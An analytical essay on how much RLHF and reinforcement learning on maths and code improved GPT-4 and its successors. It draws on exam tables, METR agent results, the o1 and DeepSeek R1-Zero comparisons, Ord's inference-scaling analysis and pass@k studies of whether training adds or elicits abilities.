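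If a model never succeeds even with these methods, developers can use supervised fine-tuning to train it on worked solutions. This can teach the model answers that it would almost never have found by sampling, and reinforcement learning can then make it use the demonstrated method more reliably.

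## What RLHF changed in GPT-4 and what it left alone

GPT-4's average score on the multiple-choice sections of 28 exams was almost the same before and after RLHF, but individual scores moved a lot. They rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives all the results, including these:

| Exam | Questions | Base model | After RLHF | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% | +13.4 |
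| AMC 12 (school mathematics contest) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% | +12.0 |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5% | 67.5% | +10.0 |
| LSAT | 100 | 67.0% | 72.0% | +5.0 |
| Advanced Sommelier | 385 | 74.8% | 77.1% | +2.3 |
| AP Psychology | 100 | 98.0% | 96.0% | −2.0 |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% | −3.2 |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7% | 57.8% | −8.9 |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% | −13.3 |
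| Average of all 28 exams | | 73.7% | 74.0% | +0.3 |

Most of these exams are short, so a few questions can move a score by ten points. The AP Microeconomics score fell by four questions out of 30, and the AMC 12 score rose by three out of 25.

OpenAI gave no margin of error, but the published scores allow a rough estimate. The 28 differences have a standard deviation of about 6.8 points. Dividing by √28 gives a standard error of 1.3, so the average effect of RLHF probably lies between −2.3 and +2.9 points. This treats the exams as independent, which is only roughly true because three of them are about wine. RLHF may have raised or lowered GPT-4's average exam score by a point or two, but a change of five points is very unlikely. Weighting every question equally, instead of every exam, changes the average difference from +0.3 to about −0.2.

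It's harder to tell whether RLHF made GPT-4 better at chemistry and worse at economics. Chance alone could explain the differences between subjects if about a quarter of the answers switched between right and wrong, with gains and losses equally likely. That would be a lot of switching, but both models missed about a quarter of the questions. OpenAI also generated each explanation partly at random, so two runs of the same model would have differed somewhat.

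On this assumption, chance would typically move the microeconomics score by about 9 points and the medical score by about 1.5. The small fall in the medical score is therefore harder to explain by chance than the large fall in microeconomics, but we would expect one or two deviations like it by chance among 28 exams.

GPT-4 also seems to have taken these exams without the images, because its scores after RLHF match its text-only results elsewhere in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. With the images, it scored 90% in microeconomics, the same as the base model in the table. Without a graph that a question depends on, the model may have to guess, which makes the individual scores even less reliable.

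### What the exam comparison leaves out

The solved questions in OpenAI's prompts helped the base model a lot. The example prompt for AP Art History has five under the heading "ANSWER KEY", and the next answer in an answer key is usually correct.

Without careful prompting, the base model may respond to a question with something other than an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the announcement released with the model, explains that the training text includes both right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. According to OpenAI, the base model needs careful prompting "to even know that it should answer the questions".

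The comparison therefore measures what the two models could do once both had the format, which leaves out much of what RLHF was for. OpenAI asked more than 50 experts to look for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4, and even they found the base model hard to use for this purpose, so OpenAI's safety analysis concentrated on two fine-tuned versions.

OpenAI did not compare the models' essays and other free-response answers, because its way of collecting them probably favours a model that follows instructions. The 28 exams also exclude the biology olympiad, the bar exam (GPT-4's best-known success), and Leetcode and Codeforces (the programming problems on which it did worst), so OpenAI gave no base-model scores for these.

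OpenAI ran benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM-8K on the base model, before RLHF. The model's high scores are strong evidence that pretraining alone is enough to do well on these tests, at least with solved examples in the prompt. They don't show what effect RLHF had, because OpenAI didn't publish the finished model's scores on the same benchmarks.

OpenAI also wrote in its announcement that RLHF does not improve exam performance and that "without active effort, it actually degrades it". The average may therefore have stayed flat because this effort offset some losses from RLHF. OpenAI didn't describe the effort, but a KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, would be one way to limit such losses.

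This makes the exam result even weaker evidence about reinforcement learning on similar problems, because OpenAI evidently put part of its effort into keeping the scores from falling.

### A large gain in truthfulness

RLHF had a much clearer effect on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that have appealing but false answers. When asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, for example, the finished GPT-4 chose "Yes, you can teach an old dog new tricks" over the proverb that you can't. The base model scored only slightly higher than GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 after RLHF scored far higher. OpenAI reported an accuracy of about 60% in its safety documentation, compared with 30% for an earlier version, but didn't specify whether that version was the base model.

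A model trained only to predict text may fail this test because people write the proverb much more often than they contradict it. This makes the proverb a good prediction even though it is false.

OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to avoid this kind of error. It had GPT-4 list the invented claims in one of its own answers, rewrite the answer without them and check the new version, up to five times. When GPT-4 found no more invented claims, OpenAI added the original and the corrected answer to the reward model's training data, as an example of a worse answer and a better one.

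OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for factual accuracy, and its accuracy on a separate set of factual questions rose by about 30 points. This is the closest thing to a test of the similar-problems claim on GPT-4 itself. The training and test questions were similar in that both required the model to avoid false statements, though they may have looked quite different. The gain is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning on similar problems adds little.

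But a large gain on TruthfulQA should be fairly easy. GPT-4's training data almost certainly included the fact that old dogs can learn, so RLHF only had to stop the model from repeating the proverb that they can't. It may be much harder to train a model to solve chemistry problems that it can't already solve. OpenAI also didn't check whether the RLHF data contained any TruthfulQA questions, so some of the gain may have come from training on the test.

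### A loss of calibration

Post-training also made GPT-4's confidence less reliable. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 should be correct. OpenAI tested this on part of MMLU by comparing the probabilities GPT-4 gave the options A, B, C and D with how often those options were correct. The base model was highly calibrated, but the post-trained model was significantly less so.

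The two kinds of training reward confidence differently. Take a set of questions on which A is the right answer 70% of the time and B is right the other 30%, and suppose the model can't tell which questions are which. If it gives A the probability p, its average penalty in pretraining is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

The average penalty is lowest when p is 0.7, at 0.61. An overconfident p of 0.99 raises it to 1.39. Pretraining therefore teaches the model to give A a probability of 0.7, which is well calibrated.

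Now suppose that the model chooses its answer at random according to these probabilities and gets a reward of 1 for a correct one. Its average reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p)

The average reward is highest when p, the model's probability of answering A, is 1. A model with p at 0.7 gets 0.58 on average, while one that always answers A gets 0.7. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the model towards complete confidence in an answer that is wrong 30% of the time.

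GPT-4's training was less extreme than this, because RLHF rewards answers people prefer instead of answers checked for correctness, and a KL penalty would limit how far the probabilities can move. OpenAI didn't say what caused the loss of calibration, but the example shows how calibration can get worse while exam scores stay the same. The model's most probable answer is A before and after training, so the change may not affect a score that counts only right answers.

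### A large gain on agent tasks

On the exams, GPT-4 gave one answer at a time. In March 2024, METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, published measurements of how OpenAI's post-training affected GPT-4's performance on longer tasks. METR turned GPT-4 into an agent by connecting it to a program that ran its commands, returned the results and prompted it for the next step.

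METR tested the agent on 195 tasks of 12 kinds, including repairing faulty servers, building a simple web server, solving programming puzzles, training an image classifier and answering difficult science questions using the web. METR believed none of the tasks were in GPT-4's pretraining data.

METR ran three versions of GPT-4 with the same basic program: the base model, the first public release from March 2023 and the June 2023 update. It also gave the base model a demonstration of how an agent behaves. The base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks (±2 points) and the June version on 30% (±6 points), a gain that METR put at 26 points. METR's most advanced agent gained about as much when it ran on GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

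METR then tried to improve the June version's performance without changing GPT-4's weights. It added better tools and prompts, and trained a separate reward model to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. With these changes, the success rate rose from 30% to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

RLHF may not account for all 26 points, because OpenAI's post-training also included supervised fine-tuning, and the June version included further changes made since the first release.

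The measured gain may also be too high. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and thought better results were probably possible. It also chose tasks of suitable difficulty for the agents of the time, and included some kinds of task only if an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, had some success on them. This selection could exaggerate the differences between the models tested.

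Even so, an effect of this size is hard to dismiss, and it doesn't contradict the exam results. Post-training may have made GPT-4 more reliable at steps the base model could already do. On a 20-step task where every step must succeed, raising the success rate per step from 86% to 94% would raise the overall success rate from about 5% to about 29%. A base model can fail such a task by writing one command in the wrong format or by drifting into another kind of text. Neither is likely on a multiple-choice question that follows five solved examples.

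The claim that RLHF added little to what GPT-4 could do holds up well for answering exam questions. It is weaker if "could do" means finishing a task with many steps, such as repairing a server, because a model that can do each step most of the time may still almost never complete the repair.

### Fine-tuning GPT-4 on particular tasks

Developers couldn't run reinforcement learning on GPT-4, but OpenAI let some of them fine-tune it on example answers. OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) reported that, in preliminary results, fine-tuning GPT-4 took more work to achieve meaningful improvements than fine-tuning GPT-3.5, which had produced substantial gains. A later OpenAI page, *GPT‑4o and GPT‑4 Fine-Tuning*, repeated the warning about the extra work, but neither page gave figures.

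AI News (2023) reported that, in early tests, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo matched or even beat GPT-4 on certain narrow tasks. Fine-tuning a weaker model on similar tasks could evidently help as much as moving to the next generation.

The Decoder's *Supersimple fine-tunes GPT-4 and sees diminishing returns in performance leaps* reports results from the company Supersimple's own 100-question test. Fine-tuning significantly improved GPT-4, but by less than it had improved GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 had in turn gained less than Davinci, an older model.

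This pattern is only weak evidence that GPT-4 would gain little from practice on similar problems, because a better model has less room to improve. Fine-tuning that halves a model's errors raises its score by 20 points if the model started at 60%, but by only 5 points if it started at 90%.

Supervised fine-tuning also differs from reinforcement learning. Its results depend heavily on the quality of the example answers, and a strong model may learn little from examples no better than its own answers. The two methods can give quite different results on the same problems, as they did when Morris and colleagues trained only 13 parameters in a Qwen model.

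OpenAI's remark was about the work needed for a meaningful gain and didn't put a limit on the gain. If anything, it counts against the dosage claim that a small amount of training is enough. The remark was also about an early version of a service, and OpenAI may not yet have found the best way to fine-tune GPT-4.

In the same announcement, OpenAI offered to build custom versions of GPT-4 for selected organisations. The work could include more pretraining on the organisation's subject and reinforcement learning designed for that subject. OpenAI evidently thought this could be worth a high price, but the offer isn't evidence that the training worked. OpenAI has since begun closing its general fine-tuning service, and new users can no longer join, according to a May 2026 update to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024).

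### Whether post-training is superficial

Many researchers suspected that what OpenAI reported about GPT-4's exams was true of language models in general. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment, the training that makes it behave as users want, only teaches it which formats to use when responding to them. If that's true, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model.

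Zhou and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens in total, with no reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from sources such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant.

The researchers then gave 300 new prompts to the resulting model, LIMA, and to several commercial models, and asked people to compare the answers. People judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also tended to beat a model of the same size that the researchers had trained on 52,000 lower-quality examples.

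LIMA could also handle requests unlike its training examples. Zhou and colleagues examined 20 answers to prompts unrelated in format to any training example, such as a request for stand-up comedy, and rated 45% excellent and 35% acceptable. LIMA was less reliable at refusing harmful requests. Its training set had only 13 harmful or offensive requests, and the model responded safely to just 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

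These are impressive results for 1,000 examples, but they don't isolate the effect of post-training. GPT-4 and LIMA came from different base models, so GPT-4's advantage may have come from pretraining, RLHF or both. The results also reflect which answers people preferred on requests such as planning a trip, and people can prefer an answer for being pleasant and well organised even if it doesn't show that the model reasons well. OpenAI's exam table is better evidence because it compares two versions of the same model on questions with right answers.

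Later work took the idea further without changing the model's weights. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes URIAL, a method that uses in-context learning to make a base model behave like an aligned one. OpenAI's answer-key prompt did something similar for multiple-choice exams. If a prompt can produce a behaviour, the base model must already have had most of what that behaviour requires.

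*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also objects that such studies show only that superficial methods work to some degree. They don't measure how much of the change made by full post-training is superficial. A prompt might reproduce an assistant's tone and most of its answers and still miss an improvement that matters on harder tasks.

The hypothesis is also vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that its supporters rely on three different kinds of evidence, namely that a few examples, a change to a few weights, or a good prompt is enough. One of these can hold without the others. Morris and colleagues, for instance, changed only 13 numbers but used tens of thousands of attempts to find them. Critics have also exploited the hypothesis's undefined terms, such as "knowledge" and "capabilities".

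GPT-4's results show why the definitions matter. Its exam scores fit the hypothesis well. Its gain on TruthfulQA fits only if choosing a true answer over a popular one counts as a matter of format, and its gain on METR's tasks fits only if finishing a long job does too. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* proposes a stricter definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a result. A similar measure for GPT-4 would be how much extra information the base model needs to match the finished model on METR's tasks. With one demonstration and a day or two of work on prompts, the base model reached 5%, and it might have scored higher with a better prompt.

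## What reinforcement learning on maths and code did for GPT-4's successors

Only OpenAI could have directly tested the claim that GPT-4 would have gained little from reinforcement learning on problems like those in the tests. Neither the *GPT-4 Technical Report* nor OpenAI's publications on its first reasoning models describe such a test.

The closest evidence comes from later models trained with reinforcement learning on maths and code. These models improved greatly, but each comparison differs from the missing experiment in an important way.

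### GPT-4o against o1

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve this reasoning, so that o1 would notice its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when stuck. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly in a single attempt. AIME is the school mathematics contest, MATH a collection of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond a set of difficult science questions.

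| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 74.4 | +65.1 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 94.8 | +34.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5 | 92.8 | +33.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2 | 64.7 | +24.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6 | 69.2 | +7.6 |
| MMLU | 88.0 | 90.8 | +2.8 |

On average, GPT-4o solved between one and two of the 15 problems on an AIME exam, and o1 solved about 11. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses are rare.

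The gains were largest on questions that take many steps. A physics problem may need a chain of calculations, and a model is more likely to get it right if it works through each one. Longer reasoning helps much less when a biology question depends on a fact the model never learned. MMLU consists largely of questions that a well-read person can answer quickly, and GPT-4o could improve on it by only 12 points.

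Whatever OpenAI did to produce o1 added 65 points on AIME and fewer than 3 on MMLU, so testing o1 only on exams like MMLU would have missed most of the improvement. Most of the exams behind GPT-4's flat average also resemble MMLU more than AIME, so that average could have missed a similar improvement.

It is less clear how much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, because OpenAI didn't say which base model it used for o1. Outsiders often treat o1 as GPT-4o with reasoning training added. If so, the two models share their pretraining, and the table measures the effect of different post-training. But if OpenAI started from a newer base model trained on more mathematics, part of the gain comes from pretraining. OpenAI also ran o1 at its highest compute setting. It hasn't described the problems it used for training, so outsiders can't judge how closely they resembled the test.

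### Further training on programming problems

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) contains a comparison that avoids the doubt about the base model. OpenAI continued the finished o1's reinforcement learning with an emphasis on hard programming problems. It named the result o1-ioi after the contest it was preparing the model for, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school pupils.

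OpenAI then measured several models on simulated Codeforces contests from December 2023 and 2024. All the contests took place after the cutoff for both pretraining and reinforcement learning data, so the problems were new but of a familiar type.

| Model | Rating | Percentile of human contestants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11 |
| o1-preview (an earlier version of o1) | 1258 | 62 |
| o1 | 1673 | 89 |
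| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93 |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the sample tests | 2092 | 96 |
| o1-ioi, with OpenAI's full selection procedure | 2214 | 98 |
| o3 (an early version) | 2724 | 99.8 |

The original GPT-4 had a rating of 392, though on different contests. Codeforces ratings work like chess ratings. A contestant rated A should finish ahead of one rated B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

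By this formula, o1 would finish ahead of GPT-4o in about 99% of contests, and o1-ioi would finish ahead of o1 in about 68%.

The step from o1 to o1-ioi is a fairly direct test of the similar-problems claim. Further training on programming problems made the model better at new ones, but the 134-point gain was modest compared with the 865-point gain from GPT-4o to o1. We would expect this if o1 had already made most of the easy gains. Some of the 134 points may also come from narrower training, since OpenAI worked on the model's C++ and taught it the olympiad's output format.

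OpenAI improved o1-ioi's results more by choosing among its programs than by training it further. Codeforces problems come with a few sample tests, and discarding programs that failed them added 285 points to the model's rating. The full procedure also grouped programs that gave the same outputs on invented inputs and scored the groups. At the 2024 olympiad, o1-ioi generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem but could submit only 50 per problem. It scored 213 points, whereas 50 programs chosen at random would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem it would have scored 362, just above the gold medal threshold, because it had often written better programs than the ones the procedure chose.

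OpenAI trained o3 with still more reinforcement learning and gave it no hand-made selection procedure for Codeforces. o3 often checked its own programs. When it couldn't easily verify a fast program, it wrote a slow but simple one and compared their outputs on small inputs. A later version of o3 scored 396 points on the same olympiad problems within the limit of 50 submissions. OpenAI credits the additional reinforcement learning, but it gives too little detail about the two models for outsiders to rule out other causes, such as a better base model.

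### DeepSeek's before-and-after comparison

DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero is better evidence, because DeepSeek named the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and tested it before and after. The training raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%.

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward had two equally weighted parts. One was for a correct answer, as is usual in RLVR, and the other was for format, which required the model to put its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. The reward did not depend on how the model reasoned. The mathematics problems ranged from regional contests to international olympiads, and all came from competitions held before 2023. The AIME problems were therefore new to the reinforcement learning stage, but the model had practised heavily on problems of that type.

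The AIME 2024 problems may not have been new to R1-Zero's base model, whose pretraining data run to July 2024, several months after the exam. DeepSeek deleted texts that shared a sequence of ten words with a test question, but this would miss a reworded copy. R1-Zero also solved 88.1% of the problems from CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics olympiad, which is safer evidence because it was held after the cutoff.

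Some of the 62-point gain probably came from learning the answer format. DeepSeek-V3 helps to estimate how much, because it comes from the same base model but had more usual post-training, with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 |
| CNMO 2024 | 43.2 | 88.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 75.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2 | 50.0 |
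| MMLU | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 75.9 | 68.9 |

On AIME, DeepSeek-V3, which had the usual post-training, scored about 24 points higher than the base model, and R1-Zero scored another 39 points higher. The 39 points are a better estimate of what large-scale practice on similar problems can add to a model that can already answer questions. They may be an underestimate, since DeepSeek-V3 also had some reinforcement learning. MMLU scores again hardly changed, and R1-Zero did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on MMLU-Pro.

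The course of training also counts against format as the main explanation. A model should learn a format early, and the benefit should show on easy and hard problems alike. On MATH, where problems are graded from 1 to 5 by difficulty, R1-Zero quickly reached 90 to 95% on the three easiest levels and stayed there. Its accuracy on the harder levels rose over the run, from about 78% to 95% on level 4 and from about 55% to about 90% on level 5.

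This result is mixed evidence for the dosage claim. A short run would have been enough for the easier problems but would have missed much of the gain on the hardest ones. The whole run took about 101,000 GPU-hours, which is a lot for a university but only about 4% of the roughly 2.7 million hours that DeepSeek reported for pretraining V3 on the same kind of chip.

The same training might improve GPT-4 less. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens with a large share of mathematics and code, including many worked chains of reasoning. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek believes that this data lets the base model produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning can then find and strengthen the good ones. The vast majority of GPT-4's data predates October 2021, when the web held almost no answers written by OpenAI's models. GPT-4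 might therefore have succeeded less often at the start and learned more slowly, but this is a guess, as nobody has published the experiment.

### Better answers or longer ones

R1-Zero's answers grew much longer during training, although DeepSeek never rewarded length. By the end, the model wrote words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" five to seven times as often. "Wait" hardly occurred early in the run and became common only after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both answer length and accuracy jumped.

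A model that scores higher after such training may be reasoning better, or it may just be reasoning for longer. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, tried to separate the two. Inference is the running of a finished model, and inference scaling means spending more computation on each answer. His method works like this:

1. Plot a reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it uses, at several settings, and draw the trend line.
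2. Find the point on that line where the reasoning model uses as few tokens as the ordinary model it came from.
3. Count the difference between the two models at that point as the gain from reinforcement learning, and the rest of the climb along the line as the gain from longer reasoning.

Ord (2025) gives a total gain of 34 points on the level 5 problems in MATH, of which only 6 appear when the chains of thought are equal in length. The other 28 come from chains of thought up to 30 times as long, which also make each use of the model up to 30 times as expensive. Reinforcement learning added 9 points at equal length on GPQA Diamond, somewhat more than on MATH. Ord attributes 82% of the gain on MATH to longer reasoning, 63% on GPQA Diamond and 92% on the third benchmark he examined.

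Reinforcement learning was responsible for more than 6 of the 34 points, because ordinary models can't do much with extra tokens. When OpenAI let GPT-4o answer each AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, its score rose from 9.3% to 13.4%. Voting isn't the same as thinking for longer, but it multiplies the computation by 64, and the result was still about 60 points below a single attempt by o1. Ord also describes the training as what teaches a model to use long chains of thought productively. His split measures how much of the improvement depends on extra tokens, which users have to pay for with every answer.

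The proportions also depend on the output length at which the models are compared. Ord used the ordinary model's short length. If the ordinary model had received 30 times as many tokens and gained 5 points from them, the reasoning model would be 29 points ahead at that length. Reinforcement learning would then get the credit for 29 of the 34 points instead of 6. Neither way of counting is wrong, because reinforcement learning and the extra tokens work together. The whole gain should count when judging whether training on similar problems raises scores.

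Another objection concerns what Ord infers from these figures about the cost of progress. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* uses "inference scaling" only for gains that come from spending more as a fraction of what a person would cost. If a model spends $1 on a job that a person does for $100, and its successor spends $10 on a job that a person does for $1,000, the successor uses ten times the computation but still costs 1% as much as the person. This is a good point about models that take on bigger jobs, but it doesn't affect the MATH result, where both models faced the same problems and one of them spent up to 30 times as much.

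The need for longer reasoning may also be temporary, because a developer can collect the solutions that a model finds by long reasoning and train it to reach them in fewer steps. Two released models can also differ in their data and supervised training, so even the 6 points at equal length are only a rough estimate of the effect of reinforcement learning.

### More pretraining instead

GPT-4.5 shows roughly what developers could achieve by spending computation on more pretraining instead of reinforcement learning. OpenAI released it in February 2025 with the usual supervised fine-tuning and RLHF but without training for long reasoning. Ord, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says that OpenAI scaled up pretraining by another factor of ten for the model and then quietly retired it.

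The table compares OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-4.5 with the scores of GPT-4o and o1. SimpleQA is a test of short factual questions. The GPT-4o and o1 scores on it come from the paper *DeepSeek-R1*.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 36.7 | 74.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6 | 71.4 | 77.3 |
| SimpleQA | 38.2 | 62.5 | 47.0 |

GPT-4.5 answered more factual questions correctly than o1 and came close to it on science questions, but it solved only half as many maths contest problems. More pretraining also helps with mathematics, since GPT-4.5 solved about four times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o. Reasoning training helped far more and, as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, did so without a pretraining run ten times larger.

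o1's base model is unknown, but GPT-4.5 helps show how much a stronger one could have contributed. Even if o1's base model was as strong as GPT-4.5's, reasoning training would still have to account for a gap of nearly 38 points on AIME. A better base model is therefore unlikely to explain most of o1's lead over GPT-4o in mathematics, though it could explain most of the lead on GPQA Diamond.

Progress across the field is consistent with a large effect from reasoning models but doesn't prove one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, found that the best models improved faster after April 2024 than before. But that estimated turning point came five months before OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview, and other laboratories released theirs later still. Developers were also spending more money and improving their training data over the same period, and the trend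 in the best scores doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning models.

### How much training it takes

OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on AIME rose steadily with the amount of reinforcement learning. OpenAI plotted this on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step along the axis multiplies the computation by the same factor. The points lie close to a straight line, which means that

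score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(C)

Here C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning and b is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* concludes that developers typically need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. OpenAI's o1 chart has no numbers on its computation axis, but the axis is logarithmic, so ratios can still be read from distances along it. On Ord's reading, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to about 66%, or roughly 16 points for each factor of ten. A hundredfold increase in inference raised it from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 points for each factor of ten.

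Suppose a developer begins with one unit of reinforcement learning and a score of 33%. Nine more units bring the total to ten and the score to about 50%. The next 16 points take another 90 units, and the 16 after that would take 900. The line must eventually flatten, because no score can exceed 100%.

The dosage claim is therefore right that the early training is by far the most productive, but wrong that a small amount produces all of the gain. On these figures, stopping after the first tenfold increase would have given half of the improvement shown in the chart. In OpenAI's later chart for o3, the score rises further, to about 88% on a version of AIME, after roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 received.

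Ord argues that laboratories could afford such increases only because they started from a very low base. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase in it multiplies the whole training budget several times. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that its model Grok 4 had already reached that point, though this chart had no numbers either. Models have kept improving since Ord first published the argument in October 2025, but their developers disclose too little about training to show whether more reinforcement learning, more efficient methods or something else was responsible. Ord's slopes also come from a few charts of one company's models, mostly on one mathematics contest, and may differ for other skills.

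A narrow skill can take much less training. In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated reinforcement fine-tuning, a service that lets customers train its reasoning models on their own problems with an automatic grader. OpenAI trained o1-mini, a small reasoning model, on about 1,100 cases to name the gene behind a patient's rare disease from a list of symptoms. On new cases, its first choice was correct about 31% of the time, up from about 17% before the training, while the larger o1 reached 25% without it. None of the genes in the test were correct answers in the training cases, so o1-mini couldn't have succeeded by memorising which symptoms go with which gene.

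This is a clear gain from practice on a small set of similar problems. OpenAI said customers might need dozens to thousands of examples. But o1-mini had already had extensive reinforcement learning on other problems, unlike the original GPT-4. The number of examples also understates the amount of practice, because a model can attempt each one many times.

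## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

When reinforcement learning raises a model's score, the model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or training may have made it find solutions more often that it could already find, which is called elicitation. If reinforcement learning only elicits existing abilities, GPT-4's pretraining limited how much such training could improve it, though that limit may have been far above its actual scores.

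Researchers usually try to distinguish new abilities from existing ones that reinforcement learning brings out by measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 2% to 60%. The trained model is far ahead with one attempt, but with 256 attempts the base model has a 99.4% chance of at least one success, so the lead almost disappears. If the base model could never solve the problem, the lead would remain however many attempts it got.

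### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion weights. They used six sets of mathematics problems to compare base models with versions that other researchers had trained by RLVR. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and then overtook them on every set when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

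The trained models fell behind because training increased the number of problems they never solved, even though it moved many success rates close to 100%. For example, on a test of two problems that a base model solves 30% and 2% of the time, training might change these rates to 95% and zero. Pass@1 would then rise from 16% to 47.5%, while pass@256 would fall from nearly 100% to 50%. In one of the researchers' own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

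Some of the trained model's loss in pass@k comes from the reduced variety of its answers. When Yue and colleagues made its sampling more random, to match the base model's variety, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. They also tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, which gave similar results. All six left pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so even if the base model limits what training can achieve, current training is far from that limit.

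Yue and colleagues then tested whether the base model could have produced the trained model's solutions. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the base model's loss on a text. A low perplexity means that the base model gives the text a high probability. On two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had perplexities as low as those of the base model's most typical answers, so they concluded that the base model could very probably have produced them.

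Two problems are a small sample, and perplexity is an average, so it can be low even when a few decisive tokens are very unlikely. Suppose the base model gives 990 tokens of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 95% each and the other ten a probability of 1% each. The solution's perplexity is very low, about 1.10, but the base model would choose all ten unlikely tokens only once in 10²⁰ attempts. Low perplexity therefore shows that the base model gives most of the solution's tokens a high probability, but doesn't show that it would ever produce the whole solution.

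Distillation is supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, unlike the RLVR models, scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. So pass@k can detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve, and it showed no such expansion in this study's RLVR models.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

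The pass@k test counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts gives the right final answer, even if the reasoning is nonsense. Lucky guesses therefore inflate the score more as the number of attempts grows. A program that picks AIME answers at random has a 0.1% chance of being right on each attempt, so it would be credited with solving about 12% of the problems with 128 attempts and 64% with 1,024.

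Yue and colleagues checked some solutions by hand to see whether the models had reached correct answers by luck. For each model, they took the grade-school problems it solved in less than 5% of its attempts. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For similarly difficult AIME problems, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one unclear case. Base models also caught up in programming, where a program must pass a set of tests and is very unlikely to do so by luck. But the starting models for programming had already been through some post-training, so that comparison is weaker evidence about pretraining alone.

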